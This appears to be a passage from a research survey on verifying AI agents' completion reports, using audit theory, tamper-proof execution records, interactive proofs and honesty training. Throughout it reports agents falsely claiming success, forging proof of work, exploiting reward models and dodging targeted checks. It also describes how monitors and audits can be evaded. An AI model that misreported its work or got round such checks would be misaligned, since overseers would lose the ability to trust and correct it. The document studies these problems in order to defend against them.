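Suppose an agent worked on two folders, and the share it completed in each is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The overseer wants to accept the job if the agent completed at least half of the work overall, but has time to inspect only one folder. If the overseer picks a folder at random and accepts when it is at least half complete, the decision is wrong one time in four. If the overseer instead lets the agent choose the folder and accepts when it is at least two-thirds complete, the decision is wrong one time in six. The threshold is higher because the agent always chooses its more complete folder, so the overseer knows that the other is less complete.

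Carroll and Egorov (2019) found that an overseer that can check only one part of a claim can sometimes learn the whole truth, if the probability of checking each part depends on what was claimed. Suppose an agent earns one point per file it reports reading, and it reports 60 files in folder A and 30 in folder B. The overseer inspects A with probability 2/3 and B with probability 1/3, and the agent loses all its points if the inspection finds a discrepancy.

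If the agent read 30 files in each folder, an honest report earns 60 points. The false report keeps its 90 points only if the overseer inspects B, so it earns 30 on average. An agent that overstates one folder earns, on average, only the credit for the other, and an agent that overstates both is always caught.

This works when the parts of a job add up or partly substitute for each other, but fails when each part is valuable mainly in combination with the rest. If the overseer pays only when both folders are complete, an agent that finished one has nothing to lose by claiming both, and a single inspection can't cover both gaps, so the overseer needs a real penalty.

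Choosing what to check based on the report can also backfire. In *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked models which parts of a question had influenced their answers. They tested the replies by changing one part at a time and seeing whether the answer changed. With only three changes per part, the test is noisy, so even a perfectly honest report loses some points when checked. If the overseer concentrates its checks on the parts a model calls important, the model can avoid those checks by calling nothing important.

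A simulated agent that maximised its score did this with 36.9% of the parts. When Zhang and colleagues reserved a tenth of the checks for parts chosen without regard to the report, the agent told the truth about 98% of the time. They also gave five commercial Qwen and DeepSeek models a choice of reports. When the expected payoff was written beside each report, the models nearly always picked the one with the highest payoff, honest or not. They adapted much less when they had to work out the payoffs from a description of the rule.

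In the folder example, a larger claim earned more credit, which made up for the greater risk of a check. A model gains nothing by calling a part important, so the added risk of a check only gives it an incentive not to. An overseer would create the same problem if it asked agents to list their doubts and then investigated only the reports that listed some. It should also check some reports that list none.

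### When the overseer checks only if it seems worthwhile

The calculations so far assume that the overseer makes the checks it announced. But if the announcement works, no agent lies, and every check looks like a waste of money. An overseer that decided case by case would stop checking, and agents would lie again. Commitment added nothing in the main class of evidence games under the second view, but there the overseer could look at the proof for free. Townsend's model assumes commitment, and the lecture notes *Financial Contracts and the Theory of Debt* point out that his debt contract keeps monitoring costs low but isn't efficient after the fact.

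Let *k* be the overseer's loss from making a check, and *D* the loss it avoids by exposing a false claim. If a share *f* of success claims are false, a check avoids a loss of *fdD* on average, so it is worthwhile only if *f* is at least *k*/(*dD*). With *k* = 1, *d* = 0.5 and *D* = 20, that is 10%. The overseer stops checking when the share is below 10%, which leads more agents to lie, and checks every claim when it is above 10%, which leads fewer to lie. In equilibrium, 10% of success claims are false and the overseer checks 40% of all success claims, just enough to make agents indifferent between lying and admitting failure.

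A heavier penalty lets the overseer check less often, but it doesn't reduce the 10%, because *L* doesn't appear in *k*/(*dD*). The overseer also does worse if it can't commit to a checking rate. An overseer that commits to checking 40% of claims loses 0.4 per claim to checking and faces no lies. One that checks only when it seems worthwhile loses 2 per claim, whether it checks (1 for the check and 1 for the lies it misses) or not.

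When failure is rare, such an overseer may never check. In Advani's tau2-bench data, about 7% of success claims were false. That is below 10%, so an overseer with these costs would accept them all, even if every agent that failed had lied.

Replacing the human overseer with a second AI doesn't remove the problem. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, modelled a solver that can misbehave and an auditor that earns a reward for catching it. The auditor pays a cost for each audit and a further cost for each false alarm. In equilibrium, the solver behaves well with probability

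(*r*_catch − *r*_audit) / (*r*_catch + *r*_fp)

where *r*_catch is the auditor's reward for a catch, *r*_audit the cost of an audit and *r*_fp the cost of a false alarm. If a catch earns 10, an audit costs 1 and false alarms cost nothing, the solver behaves 90% of the time. If a false alarm costs 2, this falls to 75%. The solver's own penalty isn't in the formula. Raising it makes the auditor look less often, as in the case of the human overseer.

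Training also does not reliably lead to this equilibrium. Agarwal and colleagues therefore change the rewards as training proceeds, using an algorithm that tries several reward settings and favours those that have worked best. When they applied this to Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model, on programming tasks, hallucinations fell by as much as 52% compared with their best alternative. On a separate coding benchmark, hallucinations fell by 32% compared with training under a fixed reward.

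A simpler option is for the overseer to set aside a budget for checks in advance and have a program randomly pick which completion reports to check, so that nobody decides each time whether a check is worthwhile.

### Paying a supplier for AI work

Economists and computer scientists have begun to apply this reasoning to companies that buy AI work from a supplier. The buyer can't see which model the supplier runs, so the supplier may use a cheaper one. *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (Saig, Garbuz and colleagues, 2026) studies contracts in which the buyer first gets a cheap, rough signal of quality and then decides whether to pay for a proper inspection.

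They calculated the best contract for a set of 805 questions, using recorded answers from three OpenAI models. The rough signal was whether an answer was longer than 250 characters, and for the inspection, a person compared the answer with one from GPT-4. Under the best contract, the buyer inspects only the short answers and pays $0.47 if the person prefers the supplier's answer. The buyer pays $0.03 for a long answer without inspection. Assuming a preferred answer is worth $2, the buyer gains an average of $1.00 per question, 14% more than under the best contract that can't adapt.

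In a second case, the buyer runs two software tests on a coding model's work and can then pay to run a larger set. When tests are cheap, the buyer does best to run the larger set on work that passed both of the first two, which fits the advice to check high claims. As tests get more expensive, the buyer should instead run it on work that failed both, and eventually not run it at all.

Inspection can also cost as much as the buyer would gain from the work. Suppose good work costs the supplier 1 and is worth 2 to the buyer, but the buyer can tell it from worthless work only by paying 1 for an inspection. After paying for both the work and the inspection, the buyer has gained nothing.

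Saig and colleagues don't allow fines, so their buyer relies on rewards. If the buyer inspects at random, it can halve the inspection rate and double the payment for work that passes. The supplier earns the same on average, and the buyer spends half as much on inspections. The buyer can repeat this without limit, so no best contract exists, and under contracts that come close, the buyer pays enormous sums with tiny probabilities. Townsend's vanishing audits have the same defect, with punishments in place of payments. A best contract does exist if the buyer can't commit to an inspection rate, or if an inspection may only lower the payment. Under either restriction, random inspection still saves money in some cases.

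*Contracting for LLM Delegation* (Sreenivas and Larson, 2026) examines a buyer that doesn't need to inspect because it can see the quality of the result. The buyer pays the supplier a share of the result's value, and the supplier chooses a model and how much computation to use. The supplier uses the cheaper model if its share is below a certain threshold and the better model if its share is above it.

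The buyer can keep most of the value. If there is only one model and the supplier starts to work at a 4% share of the value, the best offer under the paper's formula is 20%, which gets the buyer 80% of the quality the model could reach with unlimited computation. Under such a contract, the buyer pays for the quality it sees, so a completion report would be irrelevant. For most delegated work, though, observing the quality costs money.

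### Audits during training

Two experiments have tested audits as part of training, using models that could earn reward without doing the work properly. Neither experiment involved completion reports.

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) trained a model with half a billion parameters to replace digits in a sequence according to given rules. The automatic checker looked only at the last two digits. Without audits, the model's score rose while the share of fully correct answers fell. The researchers then audited 100%, 50% or 25% of accepted answers. At all three rates, correct answers became more common and wrong answers that passed the checker became rarer.

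Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, tested whether larger fines can make up for fewer audits. They trained a small Qwen model using scores from a second model, called a reward model, which the first learns to exploit. They audited a random share of answers by replacing the score with one from two better reward models, and fined the Qwen model if the original score had been much too high. The product of the audit rate and the fine was the same in all three versions: 2% of answers audited with a fine of 50, 5% with a fine of 20, and 20% with a fine of 5.

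By the condition *pd* ≥ (*g* − *h*)/(*g* + *L*), rare, severe audits and frequent, mild ones should deter about equally well, with a slight advantage for frequent audits because an exposed agent also loses *g*. The actual difference was larger. Independent judges preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's in 66.6% of comparisons without audits, 67.2% with rare, severe audits and 71.4% with frequent, mild ones.

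Wang and colleagues think this is partly because, after a rare and very large penalty, a few answers dominate the next adjustment to the model. A person can be deterred by hearing about severe penalties, but a model in training learns about a penalty mainly by receiving it. An overseer that trains agents should therefore use the lower rows of the table with caution. The models had no more than two billion parameters, so larger ones could behave differently.

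They also tried auditing only suspicious answers, those that one reward model scored much higher than another did. Judges preferred the resulting model's answers 73.1% of the time, the best result from partial audits. But the rule audited 8.2% of answers instead of the planned 5%, and per audit it was no better than choosing at random. Slightly more answers than expected also fell just below the threshold for suspicion. This is only weak evidence that the model had begun to learn where the threshold was, since the difference from random auditing could be due to chance.

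### Penalties for honest mistakes

Heavy penalties for false reports would also fall on agents that mistakenly believe they have finished and on agents that have finished but fail a faulty check. Audit theory often assumes that checks are perfect, and *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026) leaves noisy or partial verification to future work.

Checks can also raise false alarms. Let *e* be the chance that a check judges a true claim false. Honest agents then lose *pe*(*g* + *L*) on average. If the overseer checks only as often as it must to deter lying, this loss equals (*e*/*d*)(*g* − *h*), which doesn't depend on the penalty *L*. With *e* = 0.05 and *d* = 0.5, honest agents lose a tenth of the gap between the payoffs for success and admission.

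A larger penalty concentrates an honest agent's losses in fewer claims without changing the average. With *L* = 4, the agent loses 5 on 2% of its true claims, and with *L* = 99, it loses 100 on 0.1% of them. Both average 0.1 per true claim. Reducing the average loss for honest agents therefore requires more accurate checks, not lighter penalties. Wang and colleagues' results are still a reason to avoid rare, huge losses in training.

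Agents are often honestly unsure whether they have succeeded, which is harder to deal with. If an agent is right with probability *b* and checks raise no false alarms, it gains by claiming success whenever *b* is at least 1 − (*g* − *h*)/[*pd*(*g* + *L*)]. At the minimum rate of checking, this threshold is zero, so an agent with any chance of being right will say "done". If the overseer in the example still checks 40% of claims but wants to hear "done" only from agents that are at least half sure, it has to raise the penalty from 4 to 9. To hear it only from agents that are at least 90% sure, it has to raise the penalty to 49.

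So a penalty that looks excessive as a deterrent to lying may be about right for making agents verify their work. But the same penalty also leads an agent that is 85% sure it succeeded to report failure, and the overseer may then discard good work. In the experiments by Agarwal and colleagues, a solver trained without an auditor learned to decline to answer almost every time. Agents need a report between "done" and "failed", such as "done, but I couldn't confirm that the refund went through". This report should earn a higher reward than an admission of failure and carry no penalty if the refund turns out to be missing.

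It also helps to penalise overclaims more heavily than false successes. An agent can consult its own transcript, so it has little excuse for reporting a test that it never ran, and a heavy penalty for this will seldom fall on an honest agent. If the refund system silently dropped a properly submitted form, the overseer could withhold the reward without adding a penalty, but this would weaken the deterrent against agents that knew the refund had failed. The overseer can restore some of that deterrent by requiring the agent to look up the refund before reporting, because an agent that skips this step and reports success has then overclaimed.

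When work is repeated, the overseer can also wait for evidence to accumulate before it penalises anyone. *Anytime Contracts for AI Services* (Velasevic, Saig and Mazumdar, 2026) presents contracts that limit the chance of denying payment to an honest supplier, however long the client keeps buying. After each task, the client updates the odds that the supplier is using a cheaper model. To keep the chance of wrongly denying payment below 5%, the client pays unless the evidence favours the cheaper model by more than 20 to 1.

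In their data, for example, Claude Opus 4.1 solved 61% of a set of coding tasks and Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 50%. A supplier that promised the better model would have to fail its first 13 tasks before the client withheld payment. The contract needs a larger budget than one that pays only when the evidence favours the supplier. It is also slow to expose cheating. If the supplier used the weaker model throughout, the evidence against it would take about 120 tasks, on average, to reach 20 to 1.

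## Fourth view: rely on records the agent cannot write

The first two views assume that an agent can withhold proof but cannot forge it. That assumption fails if the agent writes the logs, tests and summaries meant to prove its work, because the agent can also forge any further proof the overseer demands. Researchers have caught agents falsifying transcripts of their own work. Under the fourth view, the software around the agent records the agent's work, stores the record where the agent cannot write, and passes it to the overseer regardless of what the agent reports.

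### When the agent can forge its proof

Forging usually takes some effort, so most evidence from agents falls between hard evidence and cheap talk. Kartik (2008) modeled this middle ground in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*. A sender can claim to be better than it is, but it loses more the bigger the lie. Almost every sender exaggerates. The receiver expects this and discounts what it hears, so a sender that told the truth would be underrated. Senders at the low end still make distinguishable claims, while those at the high end all make the highest ones. The less senders lose by lying, the more of them make the highest claims and the less the receiver learns.

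In the review of 100 files, suppose forging one receipt is as bad for the agent as losing a fraction *f* of the credit for one file. If *f* is 1 or more, nobody forges and the first view works as before. If *f* is 0.75, there is an equilibrium in which agents that read fewer than 50 files show a third more receipts than they earned, and the rest show 100. The overseer correctly takes 40 receipts to mean 30 files, so an agent that read 30 files and shows 30 receipts gets credit for only 22 or 23. If *f* is below 0.5, every agent shows 100 receipts, and the overseer learns no more from them than from a bare "done".

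So presuming the worst about missing receipts stops working long before forging becomes free. Deciding in advance how receipts will be rewarded holds up better. *Optimal Contracts Under Costly State Falsification* (Lacker and Weinberg, 1989) considers a person with an uncertain income who shares the risk with a partner and can falsify the income at a cost. For many kinds of cost, the best contract that gives no reason to falsify has terms that are flat for low incomes and then rise with income, but by less than the income itself. When payment depends less on the evidence, there is less to gain from forging it.

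An overseer of the file review can do the same by letting each receipt raise the agent's credit by only a fraction *f* of a file. When *f* is 0.5, the most accurate schedule of this kind gives an agent credit for 25 files with no receipts and half a file more for each receipt, up to 75 files. No agent gains by forging, so the overseer learns exactly how many files each agent read. But the overseer must commit to giving credit that it knows is wrong. The table shows the average squared error in the agents' credit, as a percentage of the error with no evidence.

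| Cost of forging a receipt, as a share of one file's credit | Credit follows the overseer's estimate | Credit fixed in advance so that nobody forges |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | 0% | 0% |
| 0.9 | 0.8% | 1% |
| 0.75 | 12.5% | 6% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 25% |
| 0.25 | 100% | 56% |
| 0 | 100% | 100% |

When the cost is 0.9, credit is slightly more accurate if the overseer tolerates some forging. Lacker and Weinberg likewise found that the best contract may involve falsification. *Ex-post moral hazard and manipulation-proof contracts* (2021) also cites a result by Crocker and Slemrod that preventing all manipulation is prohibitively expensive when small lies are cheap.

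An overseer that can only accept or reject can instead demand more receipts than an adequate review needs. *Test Design under Falsification* (Perez-Richet and Skreta, 2022) analyses tests that the agent can feed false inputs, as carmakers did when they programmed vehicles to run cleaner during emissions tests. Suppose a review is adequate if the agent read at least 50 files, acceptance is worth 1 to the agent, and each forged receipt lowers its payoff by 0.04. If the overseer asks for 50 receipts, an agent that read 26 files will forge the other 24. If it asks for 75, an agent that read 60 files will forge 15 and pass, but one that read 49 would have to forge 26, which would lower its payoff by 1.04, more than acceptance is worth. The overseer then accepts all the adequate reviews and no others, but half of the accepted agents have forged receipts, which no developer would want to train them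 to do. If forging lowers the payoff by even less, a demand for 100 receipts still won't deter every agent with an inadequate review, and the overseer has to accept some of these reviews at random so that those agents don't bother to forge. If forging doesn't lower the payoff at all, the test is useful only if the overseer can detect forgery.

Relying heavily on one piece of evidence also gives an agent more reason to forge it. *Dynamic Test Design* (Cetemen and Dilmé, 2026) models an employer that keeps testing a worker until it decides to hire or fire, while a bad worker can pay to mimic a good one. If the employer can't commit to future tests, it has to limit how much each test reveals, or mimicry becomes worthwhile. It ends up either deciding correctly after a costly delay or deciding at once and risking a mistake. Execution records would let an overseer avoid such compromises by making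 forgery harder than any possible gain could justify.

### What a record on every run changes

Records also help when honest agents have lost their proof. Agents gain almost nothing by staying silent if the recording system fails only once in 10,000 runs, according to the cut-off formula from the second view.

Unraveling failed there because the sender can't prove that it has no evidence, as Shaofei Jiang notes of such models. A recording system that logs its own outages would solve this, because the overseer could check whether the system was down during the run.

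If the system sends its record straight to the overseer, the agent no longer decides whether to disclose the events in that record. The agent also doesn't have to spend effort assembling proof of them. According to *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026), disclosure costs such as this effort prevent unraveling only when some senders would be worse off disclosing than staying silent and being taken for the worst type.

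The second view also required a counter that the agent can't alter, so that the agent can't run a check ten times and show only the pass. One way to build it is to let the agent start the agreed check only through a separate program, which runs the check and writes a numbered entry for each attempt. Each entry also contains a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the entry and the previous entry's hash. *Soei* (2026), a design for recording the work of coding agents, chains its entries in this way. If anyone deletes a failed run or changes its result, the later hashes stop matching. *Soei*'s prototype could check about 126,000 entries a second. Since someone with full access could recompute the whole chain, the overseer should keep a copy of the latest hash where the agent can't write.

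A chain can show that nobody has removed an entry, but not that an expected one was never written. *ClaimReceipt* (2026) therefore compares the records with a set committed to beforehand to reveal omissions. In 30 live trials, it distinguished complete evidence from a missing final record and from private evidence the checker couldn't open, and it added almost nothing to the running time.

### EvidenceNet

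A perfect log of what an agent did may still not show whether the job succeeded. If an agent changes the settings of one router, that router may accept the command while the routers it was meant to connect to never respond. EvidenceNet, which Zhang, Huang and Qiu (2026) present in *Can AI Agents Deliver Verifiable Network-Wide Outcomes Across Authority Boundaries?*, divides a network among several agents. Each can change only its own part, and none can declare the job complete. The system works in six steps:

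1. A completion contract, which the agents can't modify, lists the properties that the finished network must have. It breaks each property down into observation atoms, the smallest pieces of evidence that count towards it. An atom specifies which router to ask, the exact query, the test the answer must pass and how fresh it must be. Proving that two routers are connected takes two atoms, because each router has to see the other.
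2. The agents propose changes. Programs called wrappers check that each proposal stays within the agent's part of the network, then forward it.
3. After the changes, the wrappers run the queries in the contract. Another program, the evidence broker, stores every answer in full with its source, the command, the time and a hash. Agents can't create or edit these records.
4. If an agent makes another change through the system, all earlier records become out of date and the system has to collect them again.
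5. A separate AI model, the verifier, reads the full set of records (the dossier) and judges whether they support each atom.
6. A gate accepts the job only if every atom has a genuine, current record that passes its test and the verifier agrees. If a record is missing, the gate rejects the dossier, and the verifier can't overrule it.

For the file review, the contract could contain 100 atoms, each requiring the file server's own record that it sent the agent every line of one file.

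Zhang and colleagues replayed the commands from 45 recorded runs on small test networks. A separate evaluator, which the agents couldn't access, found that 32 runs had achieved the goal and 13 had not. EvidenceNet's decision was right in all 45. A comparison system that saw only the commands and their immediate results rejected every run, including the 32 successes. It was bound to do poorly because it never saw the network after the changes, but an overseer with only an action log has the same limitation.

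The researchers then tampered with the evidence from three successful runs. They prepared 27 dossiers containing records from the wrong router, substituted records, or records made before a fault occurred. A system that judged only the contents of the records accepted all 27, and the gate rejected all 27. The network was working in 18 of these cases, so the gate also rejects good work when the evidence for it is faulty. After such a rejection, an overseer should collect fresh evidence before penalising anyone.

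Most of the credit belongs to the fixed rules, because the verifier, with either of two models, accepted all 24 dossiers that the researchers had given defects the rules didn't cover. The evidence also helped agents make repairs. In nine runs with a deliberately misconfigured router, agents that learned which atoms had failed fixed the fault every time, but they sent commands to all three routers though only one was faulty.

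The guarantee depends on the broker, the gate and the routers all being trustworthy. The prototype can't detect changes that bypass the wrappers, and a compromised router could report a false state, which the broker would record.

### Why an intact record can be false

A record can reach the overseer unaltered and still be untrue. Brömme (2026), in *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes*, sets out which claims each common safeguard can support and which it leaves open. The paper tests no system, but its distinctions are useful when deciding what proof to ask for.

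| Safeguard | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Hash | The record matches the version originally stored | Whether that version was true |
| Signature | A particular key signed the record | Whether the signer was honest |
| Outside timestamp | The record existed by a certain time | When the event itself happened |
| Logging program | The event passed through the logger | Whether other events bypassed it |

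Suppose an agent writes "I checked every step of the proof" in a log, and the system hashes, signs and timestamps the entry. The overseer can be sure that the agent wrote the sentence, but has no more evidence that it checked the proof. Brömme points out that the agent under evaluation may be the component that reports the action. The overseer should therefore look for entries that a tool produced, such as a file server's list of the lines it sent, and treat the agent's own entries as unverified claims, however well the system protects them.

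A log can also mislead by being incomplete. Brömme measures coverage as *C* = *M*/*N*, where *N* is the number of events that the log should contain and *M* is the number of those for which it has a valid record. If the agent read 60 of 100 files, *C* is 0.6. But if the overseer takes *N* from the log, it finds 60 records for 60 files and concludes that coverage is complete. The overseer has to get *N* from somewhere else, such as the task description. Even a log with full coverage can miss events that nobody thought to expect.

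The same caution applies to whoever reads the records. Brömme recommends keeping the agents that do the work, the system that records it and the auditor that assesses it under separate control with separate keys. Otherwise, a compromised auditor could issue a properly signed finding that misdescribes the evidence. The paper leaves open whether auditing the auditor would help or only create the same problem with the second auditor.

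### From a claim back to its evidence

Complete records are of little use to an overseer who has no time to read them. *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) describes a tool that lets a reviewer trace a claim in the agent's report back to the evidence. The tool runs alongside an unmodified session of OpenAI's coding agent Codex and copies the messages, commands and results. It then groups these into units of work, such as a command with its output, and the units into phases, such as inspecting, editing and testing. Labelled links show which step produced a file, which test checked it and which claim it supports.

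In one example, Kim and colleagues asked the agent to add a route-finding function to NetworkX, an established software library. The agent's first version passed its tests before the agent had checked how similar functions handle missing points. After checking, it added a safeguard and another test. The final report mentioned one passing test run, whereas the graph showed which test covered which behaviour. An overseer needs that detail to judge how much the passing tests establish.

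Fixed rules copy the records, but an AI model draws the groups and links, and it can get them wrong. Kim and colleagues therefore treat the graph as an aid to review and keep the original records one click away. Their evidence is two worked examples, which don't show whether the tool helps reviewers catch more false reports.

Some designs remove the need for interpretation by making the agent state its claims in a form that a program can recompute. In *When May an Agent Stop?* (2026), a trusted list specifies the required answers and the allowed calculations. For each answer, the agent must give the value, the receipts it came from and the calculation that links them. For example, if an agent reports an average response time of 240 milliseconds, it must cite the readings, and the checker averages them again. This confirms that the answer follows from the recorded readings but doesn't establish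 that the readings were true.

*Actions with Receipts* (2026) also ties each claim to a particular version of the source and accepts a receipt only if all its parts are consistent. This would help with the coding agent that called a new version "deployed and healthy" after checking the old one, because the receipt for that check would have carried the old version's number.

### When a second party can look

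Some evidence suggests that agents make fewer false reports when someone else can see the result. In Advani's customer-service data, false success was rare only in telecom, where the simulated customer could check the state independently. Agents there claimed success in 3% of failed runs, compared with nearly half in airline and retail, and admitted 79% of their failures.

Advani presents this as an observation, not proof of cause. The data include only one such domain, telecom, with 15 false successes among its 442 failures, so any other difference between telecom and the other two domains could explain the gap. The AppWorld results are weak evidence for the same pattern. Agents claimed success in 94.5% of failures on Spotify tasks, which mostly involve looking things up, and in 65.2% on Amazon tasks, where a missing order or payment is harder to hide.

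If the second party is the cause, it could work in two ways. The agent might be less inclined to claim success when the customer can contradict it, as audit theory predicts. Or the customer might tell the agent that the phone still doesn't work, so the agent no longer believes it has succeeded. An overseer could distinguish the two by comparing agents that see the result of the independent check before they report with agents that only know about the check. If the second explanation is right, the overseer should show the agent the records before it writes its report.

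### Interactive proofs

All the designs so far require the overseer to trust a program that writes the records. An interactive proof replaces that trust with a mathematical guarantee. A prover, here a powerful AI model, answers questions from a much weaker verifier, which then accepts or rejects a claim. The verifier always accepts a true claim from an honest prover and almost always rejects a false claim from a dishonest one. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) constructs such a proof for AI models.

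The claim must be that a fixed computation, run on a given input, produces a given output. The computation may consult an oracle, a source of answers whose inner workings nobody can inspect, such as a person's judgement or a database. It must also be robust, which means that the output stays the same even if up to a share *ε* of the oracle's answers change. The proof then works as follows:

1. The prover fixes the answers that it claims the oracle gave, along with a transcript of the rest of the computation. It encodes these so that the verifier can test them by reading only a few places.
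2. The verifier asks about some of those places to check that the claimed answers really lead to the claimed output.
3. The verifier picks some of the oracle's answers at random and asks the oracle for them itself.

If the output is false but follows from the claimed answers, robustness implies that more than a share *ε* of those answers are wrong. The chance that *t* random checks all miss them is at most (1 − *ε*)^*t*. With *ε* = 0.3 and 80 checks, the chance is less than one in a trillion.

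A dishonest model could still adapt each reply to earlier questions. To prevent this, the verifier saves the model's state once its answers are fixed and restores that state before each question, so the model has no memory of the others. The guarantee then holds even if the model has unlimited computing power, but it fails if the model can store information somewhere that the verifier doesn't restore.

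The proof also doesn't rely on cryptography, whereas hash chains do. Guan and colleagues consider this an advantage now that AI is bringing closer scrutiny to the unproven assumptions behind cryptography.

In their main experiment, the computation was a majority vote on which digit an image showed, with each vote based on six visible pixels. The verifier needed about 76 oracle answers whether there were 256 votes or 67 million. For the large votes, the prover took about 60 times as long as running the vote alone. The verifier's own work took less time than running the vote directly only above about seven million votes, though that threshold would be much lower if each oracle answer were slow or expensive. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that for a simple majority, the verifier could have sampled about as many votes itself, without the prover. They also selected images whose votes were robust,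 and did not count the work of saving and restoring the model.

Few completion reports meet these conditions today. "Most of these files follow the style guide" could be robust if the majority is large, but "None of these 100 files contains a defect" is not, because a single different answer would reverse it. Fixing a bug or negotiating a refund isn't a fixed computation. Agents also work with files, websites and subagents, any of which could serve as outside memory, so the overseer would have to run the agent in a virtual machine and restore the whole machine before each question. The method seems best suited to large, well-defined calculations within a job, with ordinary records covering the rest.

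### What records leave out

Some work, such as following the argument of a proof, leaves no trace that a system could record. EvidenceNet checks only the properties in its contract, so if the operator forgets a property or writes too weak a test for one, the gate can accept an unfinished job. Nobody can write a contract that fully defines success for a task such as "make this report clearer", so a person still has to read the report.

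Tests can also pass when the agent has done the task wrong. The coding agent that pushed its work to the wrong repository had run 225 real tests, and a tamper-proof log would have confirmed them all. To catch the mistake, the contract needed to name the repository and require a check of its contents after the push. An agent can also break the rules on the way to the right final state. Advani cites a study by Cao, Driouich and Thomas in which 27% to 78% of the successes reported on an earlier version of the customer-service benchmark involved procedural violations, such as skipping a required policy check. An overseer that cares how the work was done needs a record of the actions as well as a check of the outcome.

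Building and running the system also takes work. EvidenceNet needed about 10,000 lines of code on top of an existing test platform to cover six kinds of task on small networks. Every change makes all earlier evidence out of date, so it may also collect the same observations repeatedly. Zhang and colleagues suggest discarding only the evidence that a change could affect, but this would require tracking indirect effects across the network, and they haven't measured how much it would save. Broader recording also means storing more private data for longer, and Brömme argues that organisations should settle this trade-off through policy rather than leave it to whoever builds the logger.

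This approach takes the least work where the surrounding software already records the relevant state. A file server can list what it sent, a bank can confirm a refund, and a code repository can show what it received and when. For such tasks, the overseer mainly has to query those records and make sure the agent cannot write them.

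## Fifth view: train agents to admit failure

A developer can change how an AI agent behaves by choosing how much reward each kind of report gets in training. Lenders can't change a borrower's willingness to understate its income, so they pay for audits. Training rewards are only numbers, and Bergemann and colleagues point out that raising them need not cost money and that they have no upper limit. If a developer can make honest reports earn more reward than false ones, overseers should be able to demand less proof afterwards.

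The developer still has to distinguish honest reports from false ones during training. The methods below differ mainly in how they make that distinction.

### Training on impossible tasks

OpenAI's o3 model sometimes claimed actions it had not taken, said it had completed tasks when it hadn't, and made up past experiences. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that a model can learn to trick a fallible grader, even while its reasoning shows doubt, because training gives a high reward to attempts that look successful.

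OpenAI trained GPT-5 on some tasks that were partly or entirely impossible and rewarded the model for admitting that it could not do them. Some were coding jobs that were far too large or needed a network connection or hardware the model didn't have. In others, OpenAI switched off the model's tools or made them return errors. A third group lacked something essential, such as the image the user was asking about.

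| Test | Measure | o3 | GPT-5 (reasoning version) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding tasks with an obstacle | Deceptive responses | 47% | 17% |
| Browsing with broken tools | Deceptive responses | 61% | 11% |
| Questions about a missing image | Deceptive responses | 87% | 9% |
| Questions with no proper answer | Correctly declined to answer | 44% | 53% |

The first three tests closely resemble the training tasks. The fourth covers a wider range of unanswerable questions, and the improvement on it was only nine percentage points. In a sample of conversations representative of real use, a program that read the models' reasoning flagged deception in about 4.8% of o3's responses and 2.1% of GPT-5's. On OpenAI's own test set, about one in five of the program's flags was wrong, and the program missed about one in six deceptive conversations.

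A developer who gives an agent an impossible task knows that any success claim is false without inspecting the work, which is the hardest part of an audit. Suppose that on these tasks, admitting failure earns a reward of 1 and claiming success earns 0. Suppose also that on ordinary tasks the developer accepts every success claim, so claiming success earns 1 and admitting failure earns 0. An agent that has failed and can't tell which kind of task it was given gets a higher expected reward by admitting failure only if more than half of its failures come from impossible tasks. If the developer also deducts 4 for claiming success on an impossible task, that share only has to exceed one in six.

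This works only if the agent can't tell the two kinds apart. A tool that returns an error code is easy to recognise, so an agent could learn to report error codes and still claim success when it failed for any other reason. The training would never penalise those false claims.

The improvement was also uneven in other tests. Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* tested whether models would report a false value to serve a goal they had been given. When the instructions strongly emphasized the goal, GPT-5 reported a false value in 21% of runs and o3 in 1%, although o3 was more deceptive on average across Apollo's tests.

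### What OpenAI's later models did

OpenAI published the system card for its GPT-5.6 models in July 2026, eleven months after the one for GPT-5. In OverclaimBench, the three GPT-5.6 models left 219 file reviews incomplete, and Smyth and colleagues counted 205 of the reports on these reviews (93.6%) as misleading.

This is strong evidence that the remedy did not solve the problem in general, but weaker evidence that it failed at what it was designed for, because the agents in OverclaimBench had skipped work without having any obstacle to report. The comparison also can't show the training's effect, because Smyth and colleagues did not test o3 or a version of GPT-5.6 without that training.

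OpenAI's next model, GPT-6 Astra, did better on OpenAI's own tests. At maximum reasoning effort, it misrepresented its coding work a quarter as often as GPT-5.6 Sol and failed to mention a broken search tool a tenth as often. OpenAI gives only these ratios, but since Sol's rates can't exceed 100%, Astra's can be at most 25% and 10%. OpenAI chose the coding tasks to provoke dishonesty and left out its products' standard instructions against it, so users should see lower rates.

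OpenAI attributes Astra's better alignment to several changes, from its initial training data to the grading of its later training, so it is hard to say how much rewarding admissions contributed. Astra's reasoning also showed signs that it suspected a test in 9.6% of simulated coding tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. Some of its honesty in tests might therefore not carry over to ordinary work.

### Rewarding a separate confession

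An agent that admits failure in its completion report usually gives up the reward for success. OpenAI's "confessions" method, from 2025, removes that loss. *Split Personality Training* (2026) describes it as having the model give its main answer and then write a separate confession, which training rewards for honesty regardless of how well the answer scored. A model that skipped the tests therefore loses nothing by admitting it. The developer also doesn't have to narrow the gap between the rewards for success and failure, which would give the model less reason to do the task.

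The model confessed to nearly all of its misbehaviour. This doesn't show whether it also confessed to things it hadn't done, since a model that confessed on every run would also admit all of its misbehaviour. A developer therefore has to penalise false confessions as well.

The method also relies on the developer committing to leave the answer's reward in place, even when a confession reveals that the model cheated. Developers will be tempted to take the reward back, and once they do, the model loses reward by confessing. Users will routinely do something similar when they send the work back. And because the main answer keeps its reward, training can continue to reinforce a false "done" at the top of the report while it improves the confession underneath, so the confession protects only an overseer who reads it.

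*Split Personality Training* separates the two further by putting the honest "personality" in an adapter, a small set of extra weights that stays off while the model writes its main answer. Training the adapter therefore can't make the model worse at its job, whereas confession training changes the same weights that do the work. For the same reason, the adapter can't make the main report more honest.

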